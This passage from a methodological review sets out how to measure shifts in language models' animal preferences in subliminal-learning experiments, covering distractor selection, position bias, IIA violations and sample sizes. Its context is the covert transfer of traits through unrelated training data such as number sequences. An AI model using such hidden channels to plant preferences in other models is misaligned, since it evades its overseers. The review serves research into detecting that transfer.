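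| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.920 | 0.16 | 0.039 | 4.1 |

Gemma 4 has the worst index but the smallest change relative to the strength of its preferences. Llama 3.1 8B has the best index largely because its preferences are so weak that an added option has little to change. For two portfolios that differ by three units, Gemma 4's log-odds are about 4.4 nats, so a change of 2.73 would still leave the better portfolio more likely to be chosen. Llama's are about 0.12, so a change of 0.16 could make the worse one more likely to be chosen. The index is relevant to a study of preference shifts because it measures how far the log-odds moved, but it is a poor guide to how often a model's preference would reverse.

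The comparison supports Buchanan and Foster's conclusion that a model's ordering of the options is fairly stable but the strength of its preferences is not. A reversal is most likely when the model is nearly indifferent between the two options, which is also when a test based on shares is most sensitive.

Their explanation for the differences between models is less convincing. They say that a model's IIA score closely tracks its ability to treat two identical portfolios alike, and suggest that position bias lowers both. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3 14B do badly on both measures, but Gemma 2 treats identical portfolios almost evenly and has a low IIA score, while Ministral 3 treats them unevenly and has a high one. Across the twelve models in their table, the correlation between the two scores is only about 0.24.

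The five commercial models scored between 0.301 (GPT-4o) and 0.802 (Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite). The Claude and GPT scores need more caution because the researchers estimated the probabilities from repeated replies, and the index has no correction for noise like the one in the Jev study. With 20 replies per prompt, sampling error alone could lower a perfectly consistent model's index to roughly 0.8. That error is too small to explain a score of 0.301, but it could explain small differences between these models.

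### Survey answers and model judges

Removing an option can also change the odds between the others. In *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) adapted questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs, for PaLM, a Google model from 2022. One question is about how important family is in the respondent's life. Johnson explains that the model might give 84 per cent to "very important" and 7 per cent to "not very important" when the list includes "not at all important". Without that last answer, which had received very little probability, the figures might become 75 and 15 per cent.

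The odds between the two answers fall from 12:1 to 5:1, a change of 0.88 nats. Under Luce's rule, removing an answer raises the share of every other answer, so "very important" could not have lost nine points. Johnson says that models repeatedly violated IIA but offers these numbers as an illustration, without a table of measurements. They are therefore weaker evidence than the portfolio results.

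Models that judge written responses have the same problem when they rank them. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3 judges to compare three responses to the same prompt, A, B and C, then replaced C with a different response. They counted how often a judge that had preferred A to B switched to preferring B. When C was listed last, this happened in 10.5 per cent of cases for the 8-billion-parameter judge and 7.1 per cent for the 70-billion-parameter one. When C was listed first, the rates were 17.0 and 13.5 per cent. An added option listed first also tended to affect Jev more if it resembled one of the existing answers.

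Reversals are a stricter test than shifts in log-odds, because the shift has to be large enough to alter the order. But Tripathi and colleagues changed the third option without changing the number of options, so their rates don't show what happens when a list gets longer. Tripathi and colleagues also don't report a reversal rate for repeated judgements of an identical list, which would show how many reversals are due to noise.

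### Which comparisons remain valid

These failures don't make preference tests useless. Within a single list, whatever effect an added option has on the control and the trained model alike cancels out of the preference shift. Let d be the change in the log-odds of cat against lion that the distractors cause in each model. Then

shift on the long list = shift on the short list + (d for the trained model − d for the control).

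In the invented example, the log-odds were 0.69 for the control and 1.95 for the trained model. Suppose these came from a list of three animals, and that adding the phoenix and the penguin raises both log-odds by 0.3 nats. The preference shift on the list of five is still 1.25. But comparing the control's result on three animals with the trained model's result on five would give 1.55, and the reverse comparison would give 0.95.

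If the distractors raise the log-odds by 0.3 in the control and 0.5 in the trained model, the shift is 1.45 on the long list and 1.25 on the short one. Each figure is correct for its own list, and the difference matters only if someone treats one of them as the general size of the preference.

Comparing unrelated models on one fixed list is also meaningful, because it shows what each model chooses from that list. The ranking is less certain to hold for other lists, since an added option can affect two models very differently. In the portfolio study, the equivalent changes ranged from 0.16 to 2.73 nats among the open models alone, so two models whose log-odds differ by half a nat could easily swap ranks on a different list.

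Shares and odds from different lists should not be compared directly, even for the same model. Converting a result by arithmetic, for instance by dropping the phoenix and the penguin from a five-animal result and rescaling the other three shares to add up to one, assumes IIA. In Johnson's example, this calculation would have kept the odds at 12 to 1, but asking the question again without the unpopular answer gave 5 to 1.

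Combining results from pairs has the same weakness. Khan and colleagues asked Laya to compare the right answer with each wrong answer separately, then used the results to predict its answers to the full question. The predicted accuracy was within 4.7 percentage points of the measured accuracy, but the predicted probability of the right answer was off by 9 to 23 points on average. Pairwise tests may therefore give a fair idea of which animal a model would pick from a longer list, but not of how strongly it would prefer that animal.

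Running the control model on both lists would show how far the added options move its odds, but the trained model could respond differently to those options. To compare preference shifts across two lists, a researcher has to run both models on both lists.

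## Choosing the distractors

Researchers can't easily predict from an option's name how adding it will shift the odds between the others, so they need to test distractors on the model before relying on them. Magistrali and colleagues give no reason for choosing the phoenix and the penguin as distractors. A good distractor belongs to the same category as the target, attracts some of the model's answers and has no special link to the training data.

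### A selection procedure

The steps below follow from the evidence on ceilings, false signals and added options. They are a recommendation, not a tested protocol.

1. Ask the untrained model the question without a list, in every wording the test will use, and record how often it names each animal. A ready-made pool can supply names that it rarely volunteers. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), for example, uses 52 real animals plus the dragon, the phoenix and the unicorn.
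2. Put the candidates into lettered lists with the target and one reference animal, such as the lion. Rotate the order and vary which candidates appear together. A candidate's strength is its log-odds against the reference animal, averaged over these lists.
3. Drop candidates that the model almost never picks, and those so strong that they leave the target only a few per cent.
4. Add each remaining candidate to a list that already contains the target, and check which options lose share. Drop any candidate that takes its share mainly from the target.
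5. Repeat the lists on two or more control models. Drop candidates that move very differently from one control to the next, because that noise would enter every comparison.
6. Write down the final list before training any model towards the target.

Open questions are an easy first screen. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) used them to choose actors and politicians as targets, taking two names that the model gave often, two that it gave sometimes and two that it gave rarely. That range is useful for targets, but most distractors should be names the model gives sometimes, because the strength of the distractors matters more than their number in reducing a ceiling effect. The lettered lists are still necessary because a model's favourites can change with the format.

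A researcher may keep one very unpopular animal to help detect answers that don't depend on the content, but should not count it among the distractors meant to reduce the ceiling effect.

For the fourth step, Luce's rule gives the expected result. Suppose the cat gets 40 per cent of the choices and the lion and the penguin get 30 per cent each. A new candidate is added and gets 20 per cent. The rule predicts that the cat will fall to 32 per cent and the others to 24 per cent each. If the cat instead falls to 24 per cent and the others only to 28, 16 of the candidate's 20 points came from the cat, twice as many as expected. The candidate is probably too similar to the cat, as a kitten or a lynx might be.

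### Strengths measured in Qwen

Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, provide data for the first step from Qwen 2.5 7B, the model in the five-animal test. They asked the model 50 open questions about its favourite animal and averaged the probability that the reply began with each animal's name. They repeated the questions after training the model on number sequences that carried no animal preference. In one version an unbiased copy of Qwen wrote the numbers, and in the other the numbers were random.

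| Animal | Untrained | Strength relative to cat | After Qwen's own numbers | After random numbers | Change in log-odds after random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 16.58% | 9.8 | 17.00% | 13.12% | −0.27 |
| Dragon | 15.87% | 9.3 | 16.53% | 8.97% | −0.65 |
| Dog | 10.20% | 6.0 | 9.99% | 2.12% | −1.66 |
| Eagle | 3.93% | 2.3 | 3.79% | 6.34% | +0.50 |
| Wolf | 2.39% | 1.4 | 2.20% | 2.54% | +0.06 |
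| Cat | 1.70% | 1.0 | 1.67% | 2.68% | +0.47 |
| Penguin | 1.70% | 1.0 | 1.64% | 4.84% | +1.08 |
| Otter | 0.27% | 0.2 | 0.25% | 0.63% | +0.85 |
| Raven | 0.03% | 0.02 | 0.03% | 0.93% | +3.4 |

If these strengths carried over to a lettered list, the penguin, the wolf and the eagle would be reasonable distractors for the cat. The raven would attract almost no answers, and the panda or the dragon would leave the cat with very few. The dragon would be the best distractor for the panda, lowering its share to about 51 per cent in a list of two. The penguin is only a tenth as strong as the panda and would hardly lower its share. A single list for several targets, like the one in the five-animal test, is therefore a compromise.

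The panda's popularity is also evidence against Magistrali and colleagues' conjecture about their weak panda results, which is that a stronger preference in the judge before training gives a cleaner signal. The panda is far more popular than the cat in the same model's answers to open questions, but it produced the weaker signal.

The last two columns show why the fifth step needs a control that has been through similar training. Training on random numbers, which contain nothing about penguins, raised the penguin's log-odds by more than a nat. The log-odds of most popular animals fell and those of most unpopular ones rose, much like the flattening that can look like a preference shift. Magistrali and colleagues appear to have had such a control. Their paper describes a student trained on labels from a judge with a neutral prompt, although their project page calls it "unaligned".

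Yanagisawa and colleagues also found that animals with higher initial probabilities fluctuated more during neutral training, with a correlation of 0.87. This isn't a good reason to avoid strong distractors, because a fixed change in log-odds moves a probability in proportion to p(1 − p). The panda would fluctuate by about eight times as many percentage points as the penguin even if both were equally stable in log-odds.

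### What goes wrong when a criterion is ignored

| Criterion | Sign of a poor distractor |
|---|---|
| Same category as the target | The model avoids it in some wordings and favours it in others, depending on how it reads the question |
| Similar length and form | Its share changes when the researcher rewrites it without changing its meaning |
| Similar familiarity | The best-known name gains whenever the model is unsure |
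| Enough strength | Removing it leaves the target's share almost unchanged |
| No link to the training data | It moves in the trained model but not in the control, although nobody trained the model towards it |

The length of a name matters most when the researcher scores the name itself. A name's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so names with more tokens tend to score lower. Scoring the letters avoids this problem, but a much longer or more detailed option can still stand out. The critique *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) reports that a rule based only on answer length was right 93.3 per cent of the time on one set of questions in HaluEval, a test of recognising made-up answers.

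Familiarity is different from strength. Cats are among the best-known animals, but Qwen rarely names them as its favourite. Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, studied familiarity on its own by keeping each question and its right answer fixed and varying how famous the three wrong answers were, measured by Wikipedia page views. The table gives the percentage of right answers on one of their four sets of questions.

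| Model | Wrong answers chosen at random | All more famous than the right one | One very famous, two moderately | All less famous than the right one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 44.9 | 45.5 | 40.3 | 44.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 41.0 | 42.0 | 34.8 | 41.8 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 31.2 | 31.1 | 27.3 | 30.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 29.3 | 33.6 | 26.1 | 31.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 65.1 | 58.7 | – | 67.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.8 | 55.4 | – | 64.6 |

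The two commercial models tested by Abdallah and colleagues lost about nine points of accuracy when the wrong answers were more famous than the right one instead of less famous. The four open models lost nothing in that comparison, but they lost three to six points when a single very famous name appeared beside two moderately famous ones. Abdallah and colleagues emphasise a different result, that models chose popular but wrong answers 66 per cent of the time when all the wrong answers were more famous. This is weak evidence that fame attracts models, because every mistake in that condition was bound to be a choice of a more famous name. The figure also comes from DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which did no better when the wrong answers were random or obscure.

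These were factual questions, in which a model's knowledge competes with any tendency to choose a famous name. The version closest to a preference question had no right answer among its three names. Models chose the very famous name 34 per cent of the time and the two obscure names 55 per cent together, or about 27 per cent each. If models answer preference questions similarly, fame has a modest effect, and the main risk is including one name that is much better known than the rest. Page views are a reasonable first check, since their correlation with the models' own signs of familiarity averaged 0.70.

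### The phoenix and the penguin

The phoenix and the penguin may not be neutral distractors, because Cloud's group had already transferred a preference for each of them to the same Qwen model. Van der Weijden and colleagues repeated that experiment with number sequences for ten animals and found slightly larger effects than the original for the eagle, the panda and the phoenix.

When Yanagisawa and colleagues trained Qwen on numbers from a teacher model that preferred penguins, the penguin's probability rose only from 1.70 to 1.96 per cent. With a teacher that preferred cats, the same procedure raised the cat's probability from 1.70 to 16.62 per cent.

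These experiments show whether training towards an animal works, but the preference for a distractor needs to stay the same when training targets a different animal. The original experiment measured how often students trained towards other animals named each one. Van der Weijden and colleagues describe those rates as near zero for all but one or two animals, and they did not repeat the measurement. Near-zero rates are reassuring, but they could hide large relative changes for an animal that the model rarely names. It is therefore unclear whether training towards the cat also changes the preference for the phoenix. The swapped students in the five-animal test could help to answer this, because if the judge's labels affected the preference for the phoenix, it would change in opposite directions in the normal and swapped students.

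The phoenix is also the only mythical creature on the list. Mythical animals can be strong rivals, since Qwen names the dragon almost as often as the panda. Van der Weijden and colleagues also found a high baseline for the dragon, higher than in the original study, although both studies used Qwen 2.5 7B. A pilot with the test's own prompts and settings is therefore still needed, even when an animal's strength has been published for the same model. The dragon's popularity does not show how strong the phoenix is, and Yanagisawa and colleagues did not include the phoenix.

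A mythical animal such as the phoenix makes the category less clear. A model that interprets "animal" as a real animal will rarely choose it. The interpretation may depend on the wording. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* includes both "What's your top animal pick?", which seems neutral, and "Which single animal speaks to your soul?", which may favour symbolic creatures. An average over 50 wordings could make the phoenix look moderately popular when the model chooses it very often under some wordings and never under others. Training that made the model more literal or more playful would also change how often it chooses the phoenix, for reasons unrelated to cats.

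None of this proves that the phoenix distorted the published results. The simplest test would be to replace it with a real bird that is a similarly strong distractor and rerun the control and trained students. If the preference shift stayed about the same, that would show the phoenix made little difference. Until someone does this, an ordinary animal is the safer choice.

### Odd ones out

Similarities and differences between the options can also influence the answer. In the original multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, each question had one right answer and several wrong ones, and some of the wrong ones meant the same thing. If one option is that a song is about smoking weed and another is that it is about smoking marijuana, neither can be the only right answer, so a model can rule out both without any information about the song. It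 can also look for the option that differs most from the rest.

The researcher Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, estimated that a simple decision tree using these two tricks could score 79.6 per cent without seeing the questions. The version he built scored about two-thirds, compared with 22 per cent for random guessing.

The test's creators replaced the lists with pairs of one right and one wrong answer, similar in length and form (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025, *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*). Nearly all models scored higher on the pairs, which they take as a sign that models had not been exploiting the longer lists. This is weak evidence, because guessing alone scores 50 per cent on pairs and less on longer lists. It is more convincing that models performed similarly on both versions. Pairs still leave some cues, and *Judging by the Cover* (2026) offers a smaller set of TruthfulQA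 questions intended to remove surface features that give the answer away.

A preference question has no right answer, so the elimination trick does not apply, but the tendency to choose or avoid the option that stands out might. The phoenix is the only mythical creature in the five-animal list, but the cat is the only pet and the panda is the only animal that is neither a bird nor a member of the cat family. Any of these differences could affect a model's choice, and two of them involve targets, the cat and the panda.

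To check whether such a difference matters, the researcher can change the distractors shown with the target. If the cat does well beside a lion, a panda and a penguin but loses its advantage beside a dog, a rabbit and a hamster of similar total strength, its score depended partly on being the only pet. Similarity effects could produce the same result, so this check can show that the choice of distractors matters, but not exactly why.

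### "None of these" and "no preference"

A researcher can also add options that let the model avoid choosing an animal. The model can choose "none of these" if its favourite is missing, or "no preference" if it likes the animals equally or has no favourite. These should be separate options, because otherwise a model that prefers an unlisted animal, such as the wolverine, would give the same answer as a model that is indifferent.

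A "no preference" option can reveal a change that a forced choice would hide. Suppose 40 per cent of the control model's answers are "no preference" and 24 per cent are "cat". After training, 10 per cent are "no preference" and 36 per cent are "cat". The cat has gained 12 points, but in both models it accounts for 40 per cent of the answers that name an animal. Training made the model more likely to name an animal, without increasing its preference for the cat over the others.

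A test that accepts only option letters would hide two effects of training that Van der Weijden and colleagues found in Qwen's open replies. Qwen declined to name a favourite politician in about 20 to 25 per cent of replies, and training it towards a politician made it decline less often. With animals, training reduced the share of valid replies from about 99 to 50 per cent, partly because the model began to express the trait in ways other than naming a favourite.

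However, many models rarely choose "none of the above" even when they should. Abdallah and colleagues found that models chose it only 11 per cent of the time in the version of the factual test where it was the right answer. Qwen 2.5 7B chose it 3.2 per cent of the time on one set of questions, so if it never chose the option in a preference test, that would be little evidence of whether it has a preference. DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose it 68.6 per cent of the time on the same set, more than twice its accuracy on the ordinary questions, which suggests that the phrase itself made the model more likely to choose the option.

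Newer models have similar problems. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, gave four models the ranked preferences of a group and asked them to pick an allocation that met a stated condition. No model chose "none of the above" when a valid allocation was listed, but the models also chose it too rarely when there was none. In a separate task, adding a "not enough information" option helped Gemini 2.5 Pro identify unanswerable questions, but Claude 4.5 Sonnet chose it even when the answer followed from the facts given. These tasks concern other people's preferences and have right answers, so they show only that models use such options unreliably.

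An extra option may also reduce position and label bias. In *Mitigating Selection Bias with Node Pruning and Auxiliary Options*, Choi, Xu and colleagues (2025) added "I don't know" to knowledge questions and then took the most probable of the other answers. On a set of science questions, this raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 52.3 to 60.7 per cent and roughly halved their measure of how unevenly it chose the letters. They expected the option to help because models are more biased when they are unsure, but the meaningless option "I know the answer" also helped Llama 3, so the reason for the improvement is unclear. The same phrase cut Mistral 7B's accuracy on another test from 46.4 to 9.7 per cent. Four copies of "I don't know" helped Llama 3 more than one did, but made the other two models tested less accurate.

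Since the effect varies so much between models, an extra option can't replace rotating the order. It is most useful in the pilot, where frequent "none of these" answers would show that the list lacks a popular animal. If it stays in the main test, the researcher should report how often the model chooses it, along with the target's share of the answers that name an animal.

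## Deciding how many options to show

A researcher who finds a dozen suitable distractors in a pilot shouldn't necessarily list them all. The best number depends mainly on how popular the target is before training and on whether the researcher can read the model's probabilities. The researcher can also show only two options, or ask an open question with no list.

| Format | What it can show | Main weakness | Prompts per wording to balance the order |
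|---|---|---|---|
| A pair | The odds between two options, with no third option to disturb them | Whatever one option loses, the other gains | 2 |
| Three to ten options | Which rivals lost share to the target | The added options may change the odds between the others | 3 to 10 |
| Twenty options or more | Whether the target stands out from a whole category | Many models drift towards the start of the list | 20 or more |
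| An open question | Whether the model names the target unprompted | Some replies name no animal, and most targets start near zero | 1 |

### How many replies each list needs

Suppose the researcher sees only the letters a model returns, and wants to know whether training strengthened its preference for cats by 1 nat. A common standard is that the test should detect a real shift of this size 80 per cent of the time (its power), and report a shift that isn't there 5 per cent of the time. The number of replies needed from each model is approximately

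n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²,

where p₀ is the cat's share in the control model and p₁ its share in the trained model. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal curve and correspond to the 5 per cent level (two-sided) and 80 per cent power. The term in square brackets is the sampling noise in the two counts, and the denominator is the square of the visible effect.

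The table shows this formula's results for the three starting points used earlier to explain the ceiling. L is the log-odds of cat against one reference rival before training, and all rivals are equally strong.

| Preference for the cat before training | One rival | Four rivals | Nine rivals | 99 rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (L = 3) | 570 | 166 | 94 | 84 |
| Even (L = 0) | 66 | 76 | 121 | 1,008 |
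| Weak (L = −2) | 106 | 322 | 687 | 7,260 |

Adding three rivals cuts the number of replies needed by about 70 per cent when the model already strongly prefers the cat, but triples it when the model prefers the rival. For a shift of 1 nat, four equal rivals are better than one if the model initially chooses the cat over a single rival more than about 55 per cent of the time.

Even the ideal list needs 62 replies per model. A pair of animals that start out equally popular needs 66, so it is nearly as sensitive as any longer list.

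Halving the shift roughly quadruples the number of replies needed to detect it. Under the best conditions, a shift of 0.5 nats takes about 250 replies per model, and a shift of 0.1 nats takes about 6,300. Kim and Choi measured a transfer of 0.09 nats between sloths and lemurs, so sampling letters would be a poor way to look for it.

These numbers are minimums. The formula is an approximation and is less accurate when the target is chosen only a few times. It assumes that adding rivals changes neither L nor the size of the shift, which may not be true of real models. It also covers only the two models being compared, not the variation between training runs.

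None of these numbers apply if the researcher can read the model's probabilities for the options. The number of options to show then depends on what the researcher wants to learn from the distractors and how much adding more of them changes the odds.

### Why exam writers recommend three options

Researchers on human testing have studied the number of options for decades. In 1964 Amos Tversky argued that three is best when the total number of options in a test is fixed. With room for 60 options, a test could have 30 questions with two options each, 20 with three or 12 with five. The number of different ways to fill in the answer sheet is then

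- 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, with two options
- 3²⁰, or about 3.49 billion, with three options
- 5¹², or about 0.24 billion, with five options.

A test with more possible answer patterns can distinguish more people. If N options are divided into questions of k options each, there are k^(N/k) possible patterns. For a fixed N, this number is largest when (ln k)/k is largest, at k ≈ 2.72, and the best whole number is three.

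Michael Rodriguez reached the same recommendation empirically in a 2005 meta-analysis of 27 published articles. According to Rodriguez (2014), cutting questions from four or five options to three had, on average, little or no effect on their difficulty, how well they separated strong from weak candidates, or the reliability of the scores. Rodriguez also argued that shorter questions leave time for more questions, so the exam can cover more of the subject.

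Another reason is that good wrong answers are hard to write. *How Many Options is Enough for a Multiple-Choice Test Item?* reports that questions in three testing programmes seldom had more than three useful options. Ohio State University's *How Many Options Should a Multiple-choice Question Have?* (2018) quotes Rodriguez's similar view that three options, the right answer and two plausible distractors, are usually all that is feasible.

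Several assumptions behind this advice fail for preference tests of language models. Tversky assumes that the work of answering a question is proportional to its number of options, which is reasonable if people spend most of their time reading the options. For a model, each extra animal in the options adds only a few tokens to a prompt that already contains the question and the instructions. If the fixed part of each prompt is as long as ten options, the quantity to maximise becomes (ln k)/(k + 10), where k is the number of options, and the best k rises from three to nine.

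New questions in the five-animal test also don't cover more of the subject, as new exam questions can, because they only reword "What is your favourite animal?" Extra wordings are useful, but they don't require shorter lists, since a model does not tire or run out of time.

Counting answer patterns also assumes that every option has a realistic chance of being chosen. If the model chooses the cat 95 per cent of the time, most of the possible patterns will almost never occur. The finding about useless distractors still applies, because adding an animal that the model never picks does little to reduce a ceiling effect. But researchers can search a large pool of animals for strong rivals, while exam writers have to invent plausible mistakes for every question.

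Three is therefore not inherently the best number of options for a preference test. It can still be the right number if the target's starting share is suitable, for the reasons behind the sample sizes above.

### What happens on very long lists

Three studies from 2026 tested language models on long lists of options. All three used questions with right answers, so a bad choice was identifiable as an error. In a preference test, the same behaviour could be mistaken for a preference.

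In the hundred-option study, Lee and Son used 30 Korean sentences that each contained a spelling or spacing mistake. They hid each sentence among correct ones in 1,000 random lists of each length and asked the model to find it. The table gives the results of the harder version, in per cent.

| Model | Correct, 4 options | Correct, 100 options | Replies in the first 20 places, 100 options |
|---|---|---|---|
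| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 98.8 | 85.7 | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.3 | 71.7 | 16 |
| A.X-4.0 | 89.0 | 56.6 | 8 |
| HyperCLOVA X Think | 92.6 | 21.2 | 71 |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | 81.2 | 14.0 | 64 |

The longer list separated the models much better but also changed their ranking. HyperCLOVA X was slightly more accurate than A.X-4.0 with four options and 35 points less accurate with a hundred. A bias towards early options may explain this, since 71 per cent of its replies fell in the first fifth of the list, although the mistakes were spread evenly.

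A preference test has no wrong answers, so errors could not reveal HyperCLOVA X's bias toward early options. If the order were fixed, the model would seem to prefer whichever animals came first. If the researcher balanced the order, each animal would appear early equally often, and the model would seem nearly indifferent.

The problem also occurs with larger models and with tasks other than Korean spelling. In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) tested lists of 5 to 160 options on tasks such as finding a relevant passage or choosing a diagnosis. On 1,000 passage questions, going from 5 to 160 options lowered accuracy from 88.0 to 28.7 per cent for Phi-4-mini, from 95.3 to 62.2 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 99.3 to 91.2 per cent for Qwen3-30B. On the diagnosis questions, the accuracy of GPT-5.4, the only commercial model they tested, fell from 98.5 to 77.5 per cent,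 and to 49.0 per cent with 640 options.

The models again favoured options near the start of the list. Given 160 diagnoses to choose from, three open models chose one from the first fifth of the list between 46 and 81 per cent of the time. When Lin and colleagues numbered the options in reverse, so that the first had the highest number, the models still favoured the early ones. At least on long lists, the bias seems to come from an option's position rather than its label.

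They also moved the right answer through the list while keeping the wrong answers in the same order. The later the right answer appeared, the less often the model switched to it from the wrong answer it had favoured when the right answer was absent. The same could happen with a target near the end of a long list, so a preference acquired in training might barely show there.

Prompt length explains only a small part of these losses. In Lin and colleagues' tests, adding up to 7,520 tokens of irrelevant text to the prompt changed the models' accuracy by an average of −6.5 to +6.4 points. Lee and Son also padded their prompts, and the type and position of the padding made a difference of less than 14 points for the Gemini models and A.X-4.0, but as much as 47 points for HyperCLOVA X on the easier version.

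Lin and colleagues attribute much of the decline to a shrinking gap between the scores of the right answer and the strongest wrong one. Khan and colleagues found that the right answer pulled further ahead of a given wrong answer as the list grew. Both findings can be true because they concern different gaps. The strongest of 159 wrong answers is usually stronger than the strongest of four, so the gap Lin and colleagues measured would shrink even if Luce's rule held exactly. Khan and colleagues followed the same wrong answer throughout, so theirs is the better test of whether added options change the odds between existing ones.

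Khan and colleagues also looked for a formula that predicts accuracy from the number of options, K. For the small decision model Laya, they found that

ln(accuracy / (1 − accuracy)) = a − c ln(K − 1),

where a depends on the task and c was between 0.68 and 0.88. Under Luce's rule with equally strong rivals, c would be 1. Extra options therefore reduced Laya's accuracy by less than they would have if each had competed fully with the right answer.

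When fitted to lists of up to six options, the formula predicted accuracy to within 0.6 points on average for lists of 7 to 12 options, and 1.2 points for lists of 16 to 24. It failed on a pool of 35 labels from five sets, where the average error above 12 options was 5 points for one version of Laya and 11 for the other. A pilot with short lists may therefore predict accuracy on somewhat longer lists, but not on very long or mixed ones.

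If animals in a preference test followed the same formula with c = 0.75, four equal rivals would have the effect of 2.8 rivals. A test that starts from a strong preference would then need about 220 replies per model instead of 166. But the formula may not apply, because averaging over easy and hard questions can by itself produce a value of c below 1, and a test that repeats a single question involves no such averaging.

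These studies are good reason to avoid very long lists in a preference test. In the strong case, the test needs 94 replies with nine equal rivals, and adding ninety more rivals reduces that by only another ten. The longer list would also expose the test to early-position bias and to drift in the odds similar to that seen in Jev, where it reached about 1 nat at 255 options.

### The cost of balancing the order

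Showing a list of k options in a Latin square takes k orders, and showing it in every possible order takes k!. Asking about every pair in both orders instead takes k(k − 1) questions. If the researcher only needs to compare the target with each rival, 2(k − 1) questions are enough.

| Options | Latin square | Every order | All pairs, both orders | Pairs with the target, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
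| 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 120 | 20 | 8 |
| 10 | 10 | 3,628,800 | 90 | 18 |
| 100 | 100 | about 10¹⁵⁸ | 9,900 | 198 |

With 50 wordings, asking about all the pairs in the five-animal test would take 1,000 prompts, four times as many as the Latin square. A researcher who reads the probabilities needs one forward pass for each prompt. A researcher who samples letters can divide the replies they already need among the five orders, so balancing the order would take almost no extra sampling. For example, 170 replies would give 34 for each order.

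Averaging over option orders does not necessarily make a model's choices more accurate. Khan and colleagues averaged Laya's probabilities over as many as ten orders and gained at most 2.2 points, and they could not distinguish any of the gains from zero. Balancing the option order in a preference test is still worthwhile, because its purpose is to remove position bias.

Lin and colleagues tried two ways to improve accuracy on very long lists. One was to shuffle the list several times, collect the model's choices and ask it to choose among them. The other was to split the list into groups, have the model choose from each, and repeat the process with the winners. With 160 passages, Llama 3.1 8B was right 57.5 per cent of the time in a single call, 76.5 per cent with shuffling (5.8 calls on average) and 71.0 per cent with groups (42 calls).

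The gain from shuffling is uncertain, because Lin and colleagues also report an average of 54.4 per cent over five repetitions of what appears to be the same test. Both methods can identify a favourite among many options, but neither suits measuring preference shifts, because a knockout discards information about how strongly the model preferred the favourite.

### Pairs

Showing two options at a time prevents a third from affecting the model's choice between them. The questions are short, and the options can appear in only two orders. A set of pairs can also reveal contradictions that would not show up in a single list. For example, a model might prefer cats to lions, lions to penguins and penguins to cats. Researchers call this an intransitive cycle, and no single ranking can describe it.

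*Utility Engineering*, a 2025 study by Mantas Mazeika and co-workers, gave models pairs of very different outcomes to choose between, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. It found that more capable models had stronger and more consistent preferences, though the choices were all hypothetical.

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made each model carry out the task it picked, so that its choice had a consequence. They tested 20 models on three kinds of choice: between a short and a long version of the same task, between two questions to answer, and between two professional assignments. The calls cost about $800 in total.

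Part of the saving came from testing only some of the pairs. The 200 questions in the second experiment form 19,900 possible pairs, and Wang and colleagues gave each language model 900 of them. To place all the questions on one scale, they used the Bradley–Terry model, which is Luce's rule applied to pairs. If question A usually beats B, and B usually beats C, the Bradley–Terry model can estimate how A would do against C without a direct comparison. This makes large comparisons practical, but the estimate's accuracy depends on the assumption that each question has one fixed strength.

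They report strengths as Elo scores, the ratings used in chess, where 174 points equal 1 nat. The most and least popular kinds of question were typically more than 600 points apart, and a 600-point gap means a 97 per cent chance of choosing the more popular one. Gaps this large are fine for ranking the questions, but such a pair would be a poor starting point for detecting a further shift because it is even closer to the ceiling than the L = 3 case, which needs 570 replies.

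Position bias was the larger problem. Wang and colleagues put the two options in random order, estimated one position effect for each model and removed it from the scores. This works if being first has the same effect, in nats, in every pair. On the questions, six of the 20 models were biased enough to choose one position at least 76 per cent of the time when the options were otherwise equal.

The count of intransitive cycles used the raw, uncorrected choices. Across all 20 models, more capable ones had fewer cycles on the questions, with a correlation of −0.67. Leaving out the six biased models weakened the correlation to −0.60. On the professional assignments, seven models were biased, and the correlation among the other 13 was −0.25, too weak to distinguish from zero.

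Wang and colleagues prefer the results for all models because they consider contradictory choices incoherent whatever their cause. This is reasonable for predicting what a model will do, but less useful for deciding whether it has a stable liking for cats, since a cycle of choices caused by the options' positions is not evidence of whether it likes cats.

Pairs can give a different answer from a list, even when the pairs are unbiased. In 22 to 38 per cent of the cases where Laya chose a wrong answer from the longest lists, the right answer had beaten every other option in separate pairs, so the error arose only when the options appeared together. A researcher who wants to know which of five animals a model picks therefore needs to show it all five at once.

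The smallest useful test for a preference shift compares the target with one rival of similar popularity. Like any two-option test, it can't distinguish a rise in the target's appeal from a fall in the rival's. Asking about all ten pairs of the five animals can show which happened. If the penguin gains on the lion as much as the cat does, the lion has probably become less popular.

### Open questions

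Open-ended questions avoid the need to choose a list of options and balance their positions. Most subliminal learning studies that test animal preferences follow Alex Cloud and co-workers, who wrote 50 questions that each ask for a favourite animal in one word. Feng and colleagues used the same questions and sampled 20 replies to each, or 1,000 per model. They counted a reply as naming the target animal if it contained the animal's name as a whole word, singular or plural.

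This works well when the effect is large. Feng and colleagues trained student models on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that preferred cats. A student with all its weights trainable named the cat 3 per cent of the time, while one with the smallest possible LoRA adapter named it 87 per cent of the time. Any reasonable format would have detected this difference of about 5.4 nats in log-odds.

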